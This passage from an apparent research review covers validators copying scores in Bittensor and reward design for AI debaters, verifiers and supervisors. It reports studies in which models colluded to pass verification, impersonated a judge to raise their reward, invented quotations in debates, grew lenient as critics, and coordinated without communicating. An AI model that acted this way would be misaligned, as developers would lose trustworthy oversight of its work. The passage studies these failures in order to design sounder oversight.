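Opentensor's second remedy, "liquid alpha", changes how quickly bonds grow. Under the formula in *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), bonds adjust more slowly with low-rated miners than with high-rated ones. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, say bonds grow faster when a miner's rating is low. Under that version, a validator that notices an improving miner early could build a bond while growth is fast, but a copier would raise its score for that miner only after the consensus had risen and growth had slowed.

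*Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* simulates a validator that copies scores five rounds out of date. When one miner's correct score rose from 0 to 0.5, liquid alpha cut the copier's pay in the fifth round from 0.0071 to 0.0053 of the pool. This is a 25% reduction, not 33% as the paper states. When the score rose by only 0.1, the reduction was 6%, and from the eighth round liquid alpha helped the copier.

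With real scores from three days in May 2024, liquid alpha shortened the hiding time needed on eight subnets by two to eight rounds. One was subnet 13, where the first paper had found no hiding time that worked. With the longer sample, five rounds were enough there even without liquid alpha, so these estimates depend heavily on which days the researchers used.

Neither remedy checks whether a validator did any work. Inference Labs proposed that validators submit a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone ran a particular calculation correctly without revealing all the details. Each subnet's owner would choose a number v between 0 and 1, and a validator without a valid proof would keep a fraction 1 − v of what remained of its scores after the cuts. With v = 0.4, a validator that would otherwise have 0.9 left would have 0.54. Each proof would include the validator's identity so that other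 validators could not reuse it.

The proof covers the scoring formula but not the data that goes into it, so a copier could invent test results that produce the consensus scores and then prove that it had applied the formula to them correctly. Inference Labs acknowledges this weakness and recommends combining the proofs with other measures. In one of these, validators would at first reveal only a miner's approximate rank, such as between first and fifth, so that miners get quick feedback but copiers get little information. The proposal was still open in April 2026.

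For services whose quality nobody can verify, Opentensor suggested adapting the peer prediction rules for reviewers. Its paper also mentions occasional tests with known answers, but Opentensor did not try either idea.

### How much copying remained by 2026

Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, says that commit-reveal, which temporarily hides scores, makes copying impossible, but later says that nothing can prevent copying if the miners' ranking hardly changes. According to *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, the feature is now on by default for new subnets and normally hides scores for about 72 minutes. In the 2024 simulation, that was long enough on only 5 of the 30 subnets. Subnet owners can choose a longer period or turn the feature off.

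TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes TrustedStake, a firm that invests users' TAO, as saying the difference in returns between copiers and other validators is "now negligible". The firm gave no data, and it credited its own system for choosing validators as well as the network's defences. Even if the firm is right and returns are about equal, copying would still be more profitable, because copiers save the cost of evaluation.

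Lui and Sun independently analysed almost two years of records up to February 2025, but did not count copiers, so their data do not show how common copying was. Within subnets, validators' pay had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake, but only about 0.5 with their agreement with the consensus. Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by making pay depend more on agreement. This could encourage copying instead, since copiers with up-to-date information agree with the consensus more closely than honest validators do.

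*The Subnet Hierarchy*, by FlowSniper Research, compares what the backers of 25 large validators earned on 128 subnets in the 90 days to June 12, 2026. On the typical subnet, the best validator's backers earned 1.12 times as much as the median validator's. Four operators had the highest returns on 91% of the subnets.

FlowSniper, which places its users' stake with one of the four validators by default, attributes their success to the quality of their validation. This cannot be confirmed from the returns, because copying takes no special knowledge of a subnet and a copier could also do well on nearly all subnets. The figures do not show that any of the four copied, and FlowSniper did not compare their scores with earlier ones.

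None of these sources measures how common copying was before and after the remedies, so it is not known how far copying had fallen by 2026. Counting validators with identical scores would not be enough to measure it, because some subnets now allow validators to submit the same scores. The owners of engy, a subnet that runs AI models, offer a "light validator" that downloads the owners' scores and submits them without evaluating any miners. The owners evaluate the miners themselves and publish the underlying data for others to check.

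A better test would compare each validator's hidden scores, once revealed, with two sets of consensus scores. A copier's scores should be closer to the last consensus it could see, while an honest validator's scores should be closer to the consensus for the round it scored. Researchers could run this test on subnets where miners' quality changes quickly, leaving out subnets like engy.

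## Rewards for AI debaters, verifiers and supervisors

Bittensor has to pay validators for agreement because it has no correct scores to check theirs against. A developer who trains one AI system to check another can set the reward directly, and often knows some of the right answers. The table compares four possible rewards for the checker.

| Checker's reward | What low effort looks like | Why it can pay |
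|---|---|---|
| A share of the worker's reward | Approving the work or saying nothing | Most work is right anyway, or the reward depends on approval |
| The opposite of the worker's reward | Objecting without having found a flaw | A bluff can win over a weak judge |
| A score for matching known answers | Giving the commonest verdict every time | Flaws are rare among the test items |
| A bounty for each flaw, split among its finders | Leaving items unchecked | Flaws are rare, or other checkers take part of the bounty |

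### Sharing the worker's reward

A checker that shares the worker's reward gains from finding a flaw only if the worker then fixes it. Suppose each gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, and the worker is right 90% of the time. A checker that approves everything averages 0.9. Perfect checking and repairs would raise this to 1, so checking is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is equivalent to less than 0.1 of reward per item. If the worker improves to 99%, that limit falls to 0.01. If the reward depends on approval instead of the true result, reporting a flaw lowers the checker's own reward.

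*PROVE* (2026) studies language models that verify each other's work, and argues that collusion maximizes their reward when they receive feedback only on outcomes. The models learned to collude during the task, without any change to their weights, by writing reflections that relaxed the rule they were supposed to apply. Training them with rewards for individual turns, based partly on the verification protocol, cut the collusion rate from 65.0% to 1.0% with no detectable change in task success. The improvement held even when only one of the models had this training.

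A critic can become too lenient even without a penalty for effort. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a critic commented on a worker's answers to mathematics problems, and the worker then revised them. Only the critic learned. When its reward was 1 for a right revised answer and 0 for a wrong one, it learned to encourage the worker not to change anything, which protected right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. The critic was also too lenient when the researchers subtracted the original answer's score from its reward. As with a difference reward, this subtraction does not change the critic's best reply.

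The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic then asked for too many changes. Suppose a request for changes corrects half of all wrong answers and spoils half of all right ones. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, leaving it alone earns the critic 0.16 on average, while asking for changes earns 0.18, even though it lowers the chance of a right answer from 80% to 50%.

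Under each of these rewards, the critic got better at recognizing either right or wrong answers and worse at recognizing the other kind. Xi and colleagues fixed this by first rewarding the critic for verdicts that matched known answers, then adding a reward for the revised answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method improved results by 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and by 5.70% on others. The leniency was a failure of learning, since a critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would have scored higher under the original reward too.

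This experiment cannot show whether a worker and a checker would become lazy together, because the worker did not learn. ReMA comes closer because it jointly trained a reasoner and a planner that was also meant to check progress. Training them on one reward left the reasoner silent.

### Debate and opposed rewards

In debate, the checker earns more when the worker earns less. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be less capable than either of them, and the judge's decision sets their rewards. According to *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the proposal's main theoretical result is that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly a very long running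 time.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training with language models at Google DeepMind. One model played both a worker that solved competition mathematics problems and a critic that argued against the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. For example, if six votes favoured the worker, the worker received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers also trained a worker with the same judge but no critic.

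Without a critic, the worker learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. The worker's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was not trained during the experiment, so the worker's text must have caused this change.

With a critic, the worker's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a worker rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

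Opposed rewards kept both sides competing. The researchers matched each role against earlier and later versions of its opponent and found that the critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the worker for the first 40%. Neither clearly improved after that. The critic often conceded at first but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Under this reward, a critic that concedes and convinces all eight judges receives nothing, while one that attacks a correct solution and wins a single vote receives 0.125.

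However, the critic did not always compete by checking the worker. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the worker had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

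Letting the worker reply to the critic improved the weakened judge's decisions, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Preliminary versions that allowed draws, or that kept the critic fixed during training, did no better than training without a critic.

Debaters with opposed rewards may still have a motive for joint low effort if the effort of arguing carefully counts against their payoffs. Suppose careful preparation lowers a debater's payoff by 0.1, and the judge splits a reward of 1 equally when both sides prepare or neither does. Each debater ends up with 0.4 if both prepare and 0.5 if neither does. But a debater that prepares alone wins 0.8 and ends up with 0.7, while its opponent gets 0.2, so preparing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. As in the contest for a fixed pool, the debaters could hold back only by colluding over repeated rounds.

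A critic can also lead the judge to check less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training any of them for debate. Adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. It had no effect in the other two, where judges became much less likely to verify the answer themselves and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony without checking it.

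In those two pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognizing right answers, so the experiment cannot show which problem mattered more. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, which suggests that one independent critique provides most of the benefit when the models are not learning.

### Verifiers scored against known answers

A checker scored against known answers does not have to persuade a judge, but it may still earn a high score without doing any checking. Suppose it earns a reward of R for each correct verdict, and the effort of each check subtracts 0.5 from its payoff. If 2% of the test items are flawed, a checker that approves everything is right 98% of the time. Careful checking adds only 0.02R per item on average, so it is worthwhile only if R exceeds 25. If half of the test items are flawed, R need only exceed 1.

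Prover-verifier training uses known answers to train the verifier, and rewards the prover for writing solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), cited by Elasky and colleagues, repeatedly trained provers to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving a problem from presenting the solution. A solver supplies solutions, and two "translators" with different roles present them to the verifier.

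Each round of training first rewards the translators for convincing the verifier while keeping to their roles. It then trains the verifier to predict which solutions are right. The translators and the verifier learn from separate halves of the data, and every round starts from the original models. The verifier's score depends only on its predictions, so it gains nothing by approving a bad solution to help a translator.

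Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using known answers. Recognizing a right answer was easier for the critics to learn than persuading a judge of it. A critic rewarded for giving the right verdict itself learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly.

Guan and Hou tested a related method called prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed it to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a claim that is easy to make but hard to refute. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover chooses which one to examine further, and gets a higher reward for finding claims that the estimator has misjudged. The estimator's penalty is (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false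 one. An estimator that always answers 50% therefore has a penalty of 0.25 on every claim.

Guan and Hou trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. In a sample debate, the estimator's answers stayed near 50%. The measurements suggest that the agents had hardly learned anything, although Guan and Hou describe them as collapsing into uninformative equilibria. In the smallest model, the prover's behaviour barely changed during training, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Weak models, noisy verdicts and poorly connected claims could all have caused this, so the experiment is weak evidence of what stronger agents would learn from the same rewards.

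### Splitting a bounty and planting flaws

A developer who does not know where the flaws are can pay a bounty for each one found. Suppose the bounty is 10, 2% of items are flawed, and checking an item costs 0.5. Even a perfect checker working alone would earn an average of only 0.2 per item checked, less than the cost, so nobody checks.

The developer could plant known flaws in another 10% of items. A lone checker's average return would then rise to 1.2, or 0.7 after subtracting the 0.5 cost of checking. If two perfect checkers examine every item and split the bounties, each earns 0.6, which is still more than the cost. With three, each earns only 0.4, so at least one would do better by stopping.

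Adding potential checkers can increase the share of items that nobody checks. If three identical checkers decide separately at random whether to check each item, then in equilibrium each checks 79% of the items, and 0.9% go unchecked. With ten checkers, each checks 22%, and 8.3% go unchecked. The developer could avoid this by assigning two checkers to every item. If the bounty is a training reward, the developer could also give the full 10 to every finder, and each checker would net 0.7 however many there were.

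Raising the bounty to 60 without planting any flaws would give a lone checker the same average reward of 1.2. But the checker would be rewarded for only one item in 50 instead of about one in eight. The variance of its reward would be 6.7 times as large, so by the earlier noise calculation, a learner would need 6.7 times as many trials to learn that checking is worth the effort. Planting flaws also lets the developer see how many flaws the checkers miss.

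The developer must also penalize false alarms, or a checker could collect every bounty by flagging everything. With the planted flaws included, 88% of items are sound, so flagging everything saves the checking cost of 0.5 per item but raises a false alarm on 88% of items. A penalty above 0.57 per false alarm therefore makes careful checking more profitable.

Planted flaws must also look like real ones. If a checker can recognize all the planted flaws with effort worth only 0.1 per item, it nets 0.9 by looking just for those, compared with 0.7 for a full check. It would then miss the flaws the developer needs to find.

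### Ray's model of supervised AI teams

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies how a designer should choose a team's size and rewards together. In the model, n identical agents each supply effort e at a cost of ce²/2. The designer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort, and the variance of the noise, G(n)σ², rises at an increasing rate as the team grows. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b per unit of measured output.

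The agents dislike risk, so the designer must compensate them for unpredictable pay. Because noisier measurement makes a performance bonus riskier, the best bonus for a team of a given size is

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²),

where q is the value of a unit of output and r measures how much the agents dislike risk. Each agent chooses an effort of b/c.

Suppose q, r and c are all 1, G(n) is n², and σ² is 0.01. The best team has ten agents, each with a bonus of 0.5. If σ² rises to 0.04 and the team stays at ten, the best bonus falls to 0.2. But if the designer can also change the team's size, it is best to cut the team to five agents and keep the bonus at 0.5. Ray proves that the bonus stays the same only when G(n) is a power function, such as n² or 3n^1.5. For the other noise functions the model allows, the bonus still changes less when the designer can adjust the team's size.

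This pay scheme does not split the output, since in the team of ten an extra unit of output worth 1 raises total pay by 5. The designer recovers the money through fixed payments, here a charge of 2.25 per agent. As in Holmström's theorem, the payments only work with an outsider.

Ray then adds a supervisor that can make the measurement more precise at a cost. The supervisor also receives a bonus based on measured output, and monitors only because more precise measurement makes its pay steadier. When measurement becomes noisier, the designer shrinks the team and gives the supervisor a weaker incentive. The workers' bonus stays the same if G(n) is a power function. In discussing the simulations, Ray says that the supervisor's bonus stays fixed, but the formulas and proofs show that it changes and the workers' bonus stays fixed.

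The results depend heavily on the agents' dislike of risk. Ray argues that AI agents may dislike risk because a low payment could exhaust their computing budget and shut them down. But ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which implies indifference to risk (r = 0). In that case, the supervisor in the model has no reason to monitor, and the best size for an unsupervised team has no limit.

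Other assumptions suit hired workers better than trained models. The agents can refuse a contract that pays too little and can owe the designer a fixed charge. A model in training can do neither, and its designer can copy or rescale rewards freely. Ray acknowledges that real agents differ from one another and that the exact result would probably not hold for them.

The model also assumes that the supervisor can make the measurement more precise but cannot falsify it. If a real supervisor were the one reporting the output, its bonus would give it a reason to exaggerate, and the workers would gain from the exaggeration too.

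### Whether AI overseers are independent

Adding overseers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three overseers each miss 20% of flaws, together they miss 0.8% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they always make the same mistakes. If no copy of a model can detect 10% of flaws, adding copies can't reduce the missed share below 10%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists several open questions, including how to prevent collusion between AI agents and a monitoring system, and how to define the independence that some safety proposals require. Independence could mean only that the overseers cannot communicate, or it could also require that their errors be unrelated.

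Agents can act alike without communicating, so preventing communication may not be enough. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents built on the same model chose the same name for a branch of code. In a pricing game, agents matched one another's prices to the penny using only a public list of prices. Overseers built on one model could approve the same bad work without planning to.

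Letting overseers confer may not solve this. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, with the decisive facts spread among the agents. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%. A panel of overseers could therefore outvote the one member that had noticed a flaw.

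Splitting a bounty gives checkers a reason to look for different flaws. In the example with planted flaws, suppose two checkers each find half of them. If the checkers are copies that find the same half, each earns 0.30 per item before costs. If their discoveries are independent, each earns 0.45, because they share fewer bounties. Giving every finder the full bounty removes this advantage, since each checker would earn 0.60 in both cases.

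Designers could also reward overseers for exposing collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes adapting the leniency programmes that competition authorities use. The first agent to report collusion would avoid a penalty, and later reporters would get less leniency. This relies on each agent fearing that another will report first, so it may not work if copies of one model all stay silent. Idowu and colleagues also warn that penalties are hard to enforce when a developer can replace an agent with a slightly altered copy.

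Developers can plant flaws to help measure whether overseers' errors are independent. If two overseers each miss 20% of the planted flaws and their errors are independent, about 4% of the flaws should get past both. If 15% get past both, the second overseer adds much less protection than its individual score suggests. The cause could be collusion, a shared blind spot or that some flaws are harder to find, so the developer would still have to examine the flaws that both missed.
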